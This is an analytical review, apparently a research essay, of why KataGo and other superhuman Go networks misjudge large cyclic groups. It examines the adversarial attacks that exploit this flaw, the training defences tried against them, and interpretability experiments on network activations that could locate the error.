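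A more serious limitation is that they didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. They mention other adversarial strategies only as future research. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to the original adversary, but it lost most games to an adversary trained against it. The hybrid's 23.91% therefore measures how well it resists an attack designed for another network, and an adversary fine-tuned against the hybrid might do much better. The results support the claim that architecture can change the size of the error, but not the claim that attention removes it.

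The convolutional network learned only from human games but still confidently misjudged most of these loops, so self-play isn't necessary for the error either. The idea that the error persists because both sides share it can't explain this network's mistakes, because in human games an opponent who sees that a large group is in trouble will usually attack it. Rarity can explain them, since large loops in real danger are scarce in human games too. However, this network is much weaker than KataGo and may have problems with large groups that a stronger network would no longer have.

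Ju and colleagues think that training the hybrid by self-play could further reduce the adversary's success, but they haven't tried it. The self-play transformer's results give little reason to expect that this would eliminate the vulnerability.

### KataGo's own transformers

Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computing. Transformers no longer generally have these disadvantages. In the summer of 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, the strongest of these networks gives significantly better analysis at essentially the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often.

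The announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention cyclic groups, which are a separate problem from complicated fights in general. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks on large loops. Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the areas where Go AI still struggles, but its introduction doesn't link this weakness to any particular kind of network.

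An improvement would be hard to attribute to attention, because KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022. If the new networks learned from those games, the positions alone might explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of attention, the new networks should be compared with a convolutional KataGo network trained on the same games, using the same loops and the same number of visits. Each network would also need its own newly trained adversary, because the existing adversaries all learned against older networks and would tend to make any new design look safer than it is.

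## Tests that add cyclic positions to training

If Go programs lose to large loops only because they have rarely met them, enough practice should correct the error. Two experiments gave that practice to networks already far stronger than any human. KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues had a KataGo network play nearly a fifth of its games against an adversary that builds loops. In both cases, the network learned to beat the attacks it had practised against but then lost to new ones.

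### KataGo's own training

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions modelled on the original adversary's strategy. Online players then found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides of these games and learned from the results, without being told which moves were right.

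Even these small shares supply many examples. In every ten million games, 0.08% is 8,000 games and 0.3% is 30,000. If cyclic groups decide one natural game in 10,000, as in the earlier example, ordinary self-play would supply only 1,000. Wu described the effect cautiously in the title of a 2023 post, "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

The original adversary stopped winning altogether, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. But that adversary's training had ended before KataGo's changed, so it could not adapt. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, therefore fine-tuned adversaries against the new networks:

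| KataGo network | Time with cyclic positions in training | Fine-tuning of the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% |

The adversary for the May 2023 network began as a copy of the original adversary, and those for the December 2023 and May 2024 networks began as copies of the May 2023 adversary. In February 2024, its developers also began training KataGo on positions from the attack on the December 2023 network, so the May 2024 network had about three months of training on them.

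The rising win rates don't show that KataGo's defence was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training on different schedules, and the May 2023 network has an older design than the other two. A fair comparison would give each network its own adversary with the same amount of training. The defence clearly helped, since the original adversary had won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits before cyclic positions were added to KataGo's training, but none of the three networks was close to safe.

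Fine-tuning the adversary that attacked the May 2024 network took only about 0.7% of the computing power that had gone into the network, or 9% including the training of the earlier adversaries it built on. KataGo's training on cyclic games probably took less than this fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues estimate that all of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of that went on cyclic games, they took around 55 GPU-days, a fifth of what it took to fine-tune this one adversary. So these results leave open the possibility that the network trained too little on cyclic games.

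The win rates also don't measure how many cyclic positions the network still gets wrong. An adversary looks for whatever errors remain and steers every game towards them. A network could judge 99 out of 100 kinds of loop correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary that had found the other one. Wu said in his interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, and he could be right even if it loses 75% of these games.

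### How the loops and the stones inside them changed

Tseng and colleagues go through some of the games on their web page *Positional adversarial training* (2024). The adversary that beat the December 2023 network favours a shape inside the loop called a *double cut*, in which the stones are cut apart in two places. In one game, at 65,536 visits, the adversary staked out a large group in the centre, which KataGo had loosely surrounded by move 98. The double cut was in place by move 122. KataGo then closed the loop, and the adversary began to surround the loop. KataGo could last have saved its stones at move 210, by connecting them at the point that the adversary took next. It lost the loop on move 217.

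The adversary that beat the May 2024 network builds a larger, oblong loop. In one game, it spent more than fifty moves playing around the unfinished loop and elsewhere on the board, and only began seriously surrounding the loop around move 129. It also connected some of its surrounding stones, which gave them more liberties and may have required KataGo to detect the danger earlier. KataGo closed the loop on move 198, after which it could no longer save it, and lost the loop on move 233.

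Kellin Pelrine reproduced both attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. With the double-cut attack, he failed more than twenty times before winning at 512 visits. In several of the failed attempts he had the loop surrounded, but KataGo detected the danger in time. He finally won by arranging a second threat, so that a move against the loop also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it. KataGo avoided the connection that would have lost everything at once. On its next turn it could still have saved the loop by capturing part of the inside group, but it played elsewhere. The failed attempts suggest that KataGo had become better, though not reliable, at detecting this kind of danger, at least with the help of its search.

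He found the attack with the larger loop easier, and it worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network had by then trained on other cyclic positions for a year, but it was still vulnerable to this attack.

In that game Pelrine also made sure KataGo's loop had an eye, because this had helped some earlier attacks. If the network counts a single eye twice, as Wu suspects, an eye should make the loop look safer. But the attack also worked without an eye in the adversary's own games, so a miscounted real eye can't be the whole explanation.

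A human can defend against all these cyclic attacks by capturing the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. The inside stones have few liberties and cannot gain more. Suppose it takes three moves to capture them and eight to capture the loop. The defender can safely play elsewhere while the opponent fills five of the loop's liberties. The loop then needs three more moves, and the defender, who moves next, captures the inside stones first. A double cut or a longer loop may change the two numbers, but the defender still only has to compare them. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would make the right decision virtually every time.

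### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues designed an experiment to give a network more practice against a wider range of attacks. They started with the original adversary and a victim, KataGo's 2022 network, which had not been trained on cyclic positions. In each of nine rounds, they first fine-tuned the victim until its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved victim until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or reached its computing limit.

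This was a small version of the league suggested earlier, with one exploiter at a time. Unlike KataGo's own training, it gave the network an opponent that targets cyclic groups.

At 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It therefore avoided the endless cycle one commenter had imagined, in which a program learns to guard one part of the board and forgets how to guard another. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training window, which still held games from every earlier round.

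The final victim nevertheless lost 59% of its games at 4,096 visits to an adversary newly trained against it. At 65,536 visits it lost 42%, a result that *Beyond the Board* also reports. That adversary had trained for longer than its predecessors, but its entire training used only 26% as much computing power as the victim's.

Some earlier victims looked safer because the adversaries trained against them in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly. But the last adversary beat those victims too, so the team think the earlier adversaries had got stuck and these victims were no better defended than the final one.

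All nine adversaries attacked loops. The attacks differed in the size and position of the loop, the stones elsewhere on the board and especially the group inside the loop, which the last adversary kept as small as it could. Tseng and colleagues describe the differences as subtle to a human, but a victim that had learned to handle one variation often failed on the next.

They also trained two adversaries that took no part in the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build loops. It learned to build them anyway, which is good evidence that loops were still among the easiest weaknesses to find. Its loops are long and thin, and it leaves many stones one move from capture. To save the loop, a human only has to avoid filling the loop's own liberties, and could make one of the many captures instead. This adversary won 81% of its games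 at 512 visits after training with 5% of the victim's computing power. The other started from the finished original adversary, found a different cyclic attack, and won 91% at 512 visits.

Neither adversary did well against deeper search, and the win rate of the one with long, thin loops fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had been much less sensitive to search. The nine rounds therefore also helped the victim against attacks that were not in its training. Perhaps its value estimate now begins to fall a few moves earlier, soon enough for a longer search to detect. But the last of the nine adversaries shows that this protection is incomplete.

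### Signs that practice was not enough

The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against the adversary used in their training. These adversaries play ordinary Go very badly and follow much the same plan in every game, so a network that had learned to counter the plan should almost never lose to them. The victims remained vulnerable throughout training at extremely low visits, where search contributes little. Much of the improvement at higher visits may therefore have come from search correcting a value estimate that was still often wrong.

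Each round of defence continued until the win rate levelled off, so more practice of the same kind had stopped helping by then. Longer training might still have achieved more, because a win rate can level off for a while and then rise again, and the nine rounds added only about 256 million training steps, or 2%, to the 11.8 billion the network had already completed.

The extra practice on cyclic positions may have made the network weaker overall. With both networks at 4,096 visits, the 2022 network that the experiment started from beats the final victim in 66% of their games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The gap fits Wu's argument that capacity used for loops is unavailable for ordinary fights, but it could also be a side effect of fine-tuning, or of replacing 18% of the self-play games with games against a very weak player. Whatever the cause, it gives KataGo's developers a reason to keep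 the share of cyclic games small. Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than Wu to sacrifice general strength.

The nine rounds also weaken the idea that the error persists because both players in self-play share it. In nearly a fifth of the victim's games, the opponent attacked loops and the victim lost when it failed to defend them, yet the error persisted in other forms. The lack of such an opponent could still explain how the network first learned a bad rule. The network had trained on tens of millions of games in which that rule worked before it faced the adversary.

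### How many kinds of cyclic fight there are

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu argues that we shouldn't infer much from which variant a particular adversary uses, because once an adversary finds an attack that works, its training gives it little pressure to look for others.

Wu lists many ways cyclic fights can differ, including the loop's eye, its connections and the state of the group inside. An eye of four or more points works differently from a smaller one in a capturing race, and the eye may be of the two-headed-dragon type. The loop may be racing against an outside group, trying to make eyes of its own, or both. Some liberties take extra moves to fill, because the opponent first has to make a preparatory move or win a *ko*, a fight over a single stone that the players could recapture forever if the rules allowed it. There may also be another loop inside the first.

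These differences combine to give many kinds of cyclic position. Suppose there are three sizes of loop, three possibilities for the eye (large, small or none), two for whether the loop is of the two-headed-dragon type, two for the connections, three for the inside group and three for the loop's purpose. That makes 324 kinds. If three groups are involved and each has one of five liberty counts, there are 324 × 5³ = 40,500. Kos, preparatory moves and inner loops, each present or absent, bring the total to 324,000. This is only an illustration, because many of these combinations are impossible or don't change the right move. But if 0.3% of KataGo's games start from cyclic positions, ten million games include only 30,000 such starts, many of them similar.

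The number of kinds of cyclic fights can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary capturing races vary in most of the same ways. Wu says many of these races are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Self-play includes enough of them for the networks to learn them fairly well. Humans have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible cyclic fights, but they defend most of them without trouble by using what they know about other groups.

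The variety of cyclic fights is a serious problem only if the network has to learn them separately from ordinary races, so the argument also depends on Wu's claim that too little of what networks learn from ordinary races carries over to loops. If enough carried over, a network that could judge an ordinary race between six liberties and eight would need little new practice when one of the groups closed into a loop.

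In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives an example of a rule that doesn't carry over to cyclic groups. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, and otherwise it is usually real. This rule fails for the two-headed dragon, whose eyes look false but keep the group alive.

A network that relied on this rule would underrate the loop, while a network that counted the same eye or liberty twice would overrate it. Training on cyclic positions may therefore have to correct errors in both directions. Examples in which a loop dies could fix the overconfidence that the adversary exploits but make the network worse at recognising a two-headed dragon, so the training set would also need loops that live.

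### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Wu still considers the problem unsolved. Go Magic published his interview in March 2026, but it may have been recorded earlier, because the interviewer says the research came out "a year or two ago". Wu says that adding examples by hand mostly works, but that nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable in these positions. He expects that some large enough loop with the right surrounding details will still make it fail.

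KataGo's networks have changed considerably since the last published attack. A larger 28-block series began in May 2024. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a very strong 40-block network, trained by outside contributors, which the project was starting to use for self-play. The public training run has produced more than 95 million games. None of the site's announcements mentions cyclic groups.

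The latest changes in KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), don't concern cyclic positions either. They cover bugs, hardware support and training tools, including experimental support for transformers. A version from October 2025 added a feature that could help people study lost cyclic games. If a user follows a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can store the result and use it when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it doesn't change the network's own evaluations.

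These notes mostly describe the software, so they are weak evidence about what the networks have learned. KataGo's best-known recent defeat did not test its judgement of cyclic groups either. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap and won the deciding game by territorial play.

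Nobody appears to have published results for an adversary trained against any of KataGo's newer networks, so the May 2024 results remain the best measure of KataGo's defence. The newer networks may do better, because they have had more training and the strongest are larger. But each time a team trained a new cyclic adversary against an improved KataGo network, the adversary found a loop that worked, so it would be risky to assume the weakness has gone.

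### Too little practice or no general rule

The results rule out the most hopeful version of the rarity argument, that a small number of cyclic games would be enough to correct the error, but much more practice, or more varied practice, might still correct it. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think it might be possible to defend a program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

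Training could include much more practice on cyclic positions than it did in these tests. When KataGo trained for a week on problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, about 70% of its games began from the problem or variations on it. Nobody has reported giving a network that much practice on a wide variety of cyclic positions.

Wu's work on the 9 by 9 board suggests that even training on many varied positions might leave gaps. He fine-tuned a network for a few months on that board size alone, using a wide variety of positions, including many it had misjudged. It became much better, but he still found many lines with doubtful evaluations. Learning from large numbers of examples may leave scattered errors in any complicated kind of position, whether or not it contains a loop.

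Alternatively, the network may learn a patch, a correction that works for the shapes it has practised and close variants. This would explain why the defences fail when the adversary changes the stones inside the loop in ways that barely affect the right move. A network that compared the moves needed to capture each group would not be sensitive to such details. But the patches can't be entirely separate, or the final victim would have had no protection against long, thin loops at 4,096 visits. The network may have learned many overlapping corrections that cover part of the space between the practised shapes.

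A network trained on cyclic positions may have to rely on patches for particular shapes because its design makes the general rule hard to represent. The victims' remaining losses to familiar adversaries suggest this, especially those at extremely low visits. But a network might be capable of representing the general rule and still never learn it, because patches reduce the error more quickly during training. The win rates can't distinguish these two cases, since both would lead to success on familiar shapes and failure on new ones.

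To test whether the variety of training positions matters, researchers could train three copies of the same network on 100,000 cyclic games each, using ten kinds of loop for the first copy, a hundred for the second and a thousand for the third. They would then compare the copies' value estimates on kinds of loop that were in none of the training sets. If the error on these falls steadily as the variety increases, the existing training was too uniform. If it falls only for loops that closely resemble those in training, the networks are learning fixes that work only for particular kinds of loop.

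If a network's error stays high even on the kinds of cyclic positions it has trained on heavily, its design is a more likely cause than a lack of training examples. Repeating the test with deeper networks and with transformers would then show whether a different design lowers the error.

Wu expects a network to learn the wrong rule first and then get stuck with it. Both experiments started from networks that had already played millions of ordinary games, so they may have introduced loops too late. Training a network on varied loops from the beginning would test this. If that network learns to judge loops in general, and an ordinary network with the same design does not after fine-tuning on the same cyclic games, the order of training matters more than the design.

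Testing a defended network on loops that are safe, but not obviously so, would show whether it has only become more cautious. The network could beat the adversary by treating every large loop around enemy stones as endangered, so a higher win rate would not show that it judges loops better. If it had learned to compare the two groups in a capturing race, it would leave a safe loop alone until the race became close.

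## Evidence from inside the networks

Wu's counting rule is a claim about what a network computes, but most of the evidence on it comes from outputs, such as value estimates and game results. A network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, are more direct evidence. Anyone can read them, because KataGo and Leela Zero are open source. Only one published study appears to have examined them for cyclic groups, and it compared three pairs of positions.

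### Three loops, closed and open

In an appendix to their paper on the attack, Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's 2022 network, without search, on pairs of positions. Each pair contained two versions of the same position, one with a closed loop and one with an open loop. Both versions had the same player ahead, the same best move and the same groups alive or dead.

The team built the first pair by hand and opened the loop by changing the colours of two neighbouring stones. The second pair came from a team member's game against KataGo, and its two versions differ in the colour of one stone. In both pairs the loop is dead, and many versions of KataGo evaluate the closed and open positions very differently. In the third pair, based on one of the adversary's games, the loop is alive. The team moved one stone by one point, which left a gap that the loop's owner could still fill. They also made a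 control pair from a loop that was already broken, moving a stone without closing the loop or affecting the game.

Each layer stores 256 values at every point on the board, and a *channel* is the map of one of those values across the whole board. Wang and colleagues count the first convolution as layer 1 and each of the 40 blocks as one more layer. The closed and open positions had fairly similar activations at layer 25, but two or three channels differed strongly at layer 26. Two of them, labelled M4 and K15, stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly for the living loop. Neither was unusual in the control pair, so moving a stone is not enough to cause the difference.

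The team also compared the 2022 network with a version from about a billion training steps later, when KataGo's training included cyclic positions. On the closed loop from the second pair, the extra training had changed channels M4 and K15 in much the same way as opening the loop did.

To separate the effect of the cyclic positions from that of ordinary training, Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of the network, spaced about 250 million steps apart. The two that had trained on cyclic positions differed from the 2022 network much more than the other six did. When the team averaged the differences over each channel, these two diverged after layer 21. In single activations, the newest version began to diverge after layer 11, and the gap became pronounced around layer 16. The team therefore cautions that the layer-26 channels, which show the problem most strongly, may not be its source.

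### What the layer-26 channels might hold

KataGo therefore responds to the closing of a loop, and at an identifiable place, but it is much less clear that M4 and K15 represent a count. Under Wu's rule, each stone of the loop stores the number of eyes or liberties passed to it so far, so a miscount should appear on the loop itself. M4 and K15 differed across the entire board, and the sign of their activations depended on whose turn it was, which is how a measure of the current player's lead would behave.

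KataGo's pooling layers could spread such a measure to every point. In his reply to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recalls that in a smaller network of his own, the activations just before a pooling layer resembled a map of who would own each point. Suppose KataGo has a similar map, with values from −1 to +1, and a loop and its contents cover 80 points. If the predicted owner of all these points flips, the average over the board shifts by 2 × 80 / 361 = 0.44. Every point would receive this large signal, which would not include a count.

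The control pair can't rule this out, since nothing in it should have changed the evaluation. A better control would change a large group that doesn't form a loop from alive to dead. If M4 and K15 also differed in that test, they probably carry the result of the misjudgement rather than its cause. The comparison with the later network has the same problem, because any channel that carries the evaluation should change when the evaluation improves.

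The living loop is harder to explain this way, because the group is alive whether or not the loop is closed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the channels differ only faintly between the closed and open versions. But the open version just leaves one point of the loop empty, and their Go expert thought that KataGo probably treats a loop with one stone missing as a loop. The difference could instead be faint because the network treats both versions as nearly the same shape. Testing a living loop opened by an enemy stone would help decide between these explanations.

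An earlier layer could still contain a count. Wang and colleagues looked for differences that fill a whole channel, and found none of comparable strength before layer 26. A miscount stored on the 32 stones of a 9 by 9 loop would cover 9% of the board, so averaging over the channel would shrink it by a factor of 11. The team published interactive plots of every layer, so anyone could look for ring-shaped differences.

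The researchers did not alter channels M4 and K15 to see how the value estimate changed, so nobody knows whether these channels contribute to the misjudgement.

### How Leela Zero carries information across the board

Haoxing Du took that step in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, but for ladders. The chased stones escape if the defender already has a stone, called a *ladder breaker*, in the ladder's path. Du made 50 pairs of positions, with and without a breaker, and measured the probability that Leela Zero's policy gave to continuing the ladder. It was typically 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

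Du then used *activation patching*, running the network on one position while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Copying channel 118 alone from the position with a breaker produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect on the log probability, enough to cut the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Du needed to copy the channel only in the first five layers. Copying the next most important channel produced 15.7% of the effect.

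Information in Leela Zero can move at most two points per block in each direction, and channel 118 registers the breaker almost as soon as this limit allows. So a Go network can learn to carry a particular fact quickly over a long distance. But here the information travels diagonally over mostly empty points, not along a chain of stones. Ladders that run in other directions seem to have their own similar channels. A count going round a loop has to turn corners, so it might have to pass from one set of channels to another. The study doesn't test whether the network can do this.

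Two of Du's more general findings would help a study of loops. Information about a point mostly stays at that point and in the same channel from layer to layer, though some channels are shifted by one row, so it makes sense to look for a loop's count at its own stones. Leela Zero also stores its evaluation in checkerboard patterns spread over the board, another example of a board-wide signal that doesn't belong to any one group.

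Du couldn't fully explain how channel 118 gets its content. Du found 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the effect. The loop error might also be easy to locate in a few channels but hard to trace further back. Du left liberty counting for future work.

### Studies since then

Nobody appears to have published an internal study of cyclic groups since then. In *TReC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read KataGo's activations on 680 positions from five professional games, but they did so to measure how similarly two moves change a position. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. When they directly compared the activations after different moves, the gap between the most and least similar move was typically only 0.01 to 0.08. After they subtracted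 the activations for the position before the move, the gap was 0.88 to 1.33. Comparing the full activations for a closed and an open loop could likewise hide the effect of closing the loop, because the two boards are otherwise nearly identical.

Other work on Go explains the programs' choices from the outside. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for features that distinguish positions after a good move from those after a worse one, and say that this doesn't measure an engine's internal reasoning. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) describes a way to extract combinations of stones that together affect a network's value estimate. The method is designed to favour small combinations, so it would be poorly suited to a loop of thirty or more stones.

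Researchers have used more powerful methods to study chess networks. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split a network's computation into simpler features and altered them to see how its choice of move changed. In one position, the network did not clearly favour an immediate checkmate, and they traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence.

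### Reading the count

A first test would check whether a network holds an eye count and what it is for a loop. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that receives only the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and gives the number of empty targets as an example of something to read. For KataGo, the probe would take the 256 values g at one stone and compute a score for each possible answer k:

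score(k) = w(k, 1) · g(1) + w(k, 2) · g(2) + … + w(k, 256) · g(256)

The probe's output is the answer with the highest score. With three possible answers (no eye, one eye, two or more), the probe has only 768 weights to learn.

Wu's advice to look for miscounted eyes before miscounted liberties suits a probe, because a probe for eyes needs only these three answers, whereas a ko can make a useful liberty count fractional. He based the advice on the networks' outputs but gave no positions or figures, so it is weak evidence that they miscount eyes. In KataGo, a probe for liberties might just read the liberty marks in the input. Leela Zero's input has no such marks, so it would be a better network for that test.

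The researchers should train the probe only on groups without large loops, for which Wu's rule and the correct method agree. They would then apply it to a dead loop with exactly one eye. If the network counts the eye twice, the reading should be one in early layers and two or more in later ones. Training the probe on loops would spoil the test, because the probe might learn to correct the network's mistake.

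The probe might also learn to recognise living groups instead of eyes, since groups with two eyes almost always live. It would then predict two eyes for any loop that the network overrates, whatever the reason. Preventing this requires a training set with many groups that live with one eye or none, for example by winning a capturing race.

If the self-play account is right and game results taught the network to treat loops as safe, the probe could correctly find one eye in every layer while the value estimate stayed above 99%. If convolution fails to carry information round the loop, the probe should find no eye at stones far from the real one. If convolution only makes a bad rule easier to learn, KataGo's readings would be the same as under Wu's account, and researchers would need to probe a transformer as well. Finding two eyes would not rule out self-play as a cause either, since training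 may never have corrected the count because loops are rare.

Researchers already have suitable positions. Wang and colleagues quote a message from Wu about the cyclic positions he added to KataGo's training in December 2022. He wrote sets of positions in which the same group has different numbers of liberties or eyes. These would suit the 2022 network, which had never trained on them.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this point about a network trained on games of Othello. A small probe, slightly more complex than a linear one, recovered over 98% of the board's squares from the activations, while similar probes failed on a network with random weights. This comparison helps check that the information comes from training, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

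### Longer loops and open ones

Lengthening the loop while keeping its single eye would test how the count goes wrong. Under Wu's rule, the first double count comes at the stone opposite the eye. If the signal moves one stone per convolution, that should happen at these depths:

| Stones in the loop | Convolutions | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 15 |

The network also needs some layers to recognise the eye, which would delay all three by about the same amount. The exact figures could be wrong, because signals might cut diagonally across corners or move only once per block. But the reading should still change later in longer loops, and first at the stones furthest from the eye. Rarity alone would not predict this pattern, but at most a value estimate that gets worse as loops become longer and therefore less common.

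Wu's edits and the activation study both opened loops, but neither measured an eye count. Researchers could place an enemy stone at different points in the ring and use a probe to check whether the count falls back to one eye each time. If the value estimate dropped but the probe's reading had been one eye all along, a miscounted eye would not be the cause of the misjudgment. Leaving a point in the ring empty would also show whether a count can cross a small gap, as the Go expert's remark suggests.

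These comparisons must account for the game's move history. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* lists the locations of the last five moves among KataGo's inputs, so the edited stones should not be among those moves. KataGo also predicts which player will own each point. For the stones in the loop, that prediction would be easier to interpret than the value estimate, which also depends on the rest of the board.

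### Changing the count

The decisive test is to change the supposed count and see whether the evaluation follows. Researchers could run KataGo on the closed loop and replace only the part of the activations that the probe reads, using values from the open version. The size of the effect would be:

effect = (V(closed) − V(patched)) / (V(closed) − V(open))

If the value estimate is 99% for the closed loop, 5% for the open one and 20% after the replacement, the effect is (99 − 20) / (99 − 5), or 84%. Wu's account predicts a large effect. It also predicts that copying the inflated count into the open position should make a doomed group look safe. If the network has instead learned to treat loops as safe without miscounting, changing the count should have little effect on the estimate.

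Even a large effect could be misleading if the researchers had altered a general signal that the group is alive instead of the eye count. They can check this on ordinary surrounded groups, where lowering the count from two eyes to one should change the network's judgment from alive to dead, but lowering it from three to two should change almost nothing. A general signal of safety would have no such threshold. This check needs a probe that can distinguish two eyes from three, and the network may not make that distinction, since it rarely matters in a game.

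The same method would show what M4 and K15 do. If correcting the count in earlier layers also changed these two channels, they would depend on the count. If replacing M4 and K15 changed the value estimate but correcting the count did not, the error would have to come from something other than the count.

Researchers could also change how far signals travel in a Go network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed on a very large level because the signals for its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers altered the network's weights to make the signals travel further, it solved the level. If a Go network misjudges loops because information doesn't get all the way round, strengthening the signals that pass along a chain should improve its judgement. If the problem is double counting, stronger signals should make the misjudgement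 worse and weaker ones should reduce it, though weaker signals would probably also make the network misjudge long chains that don't form a loop.
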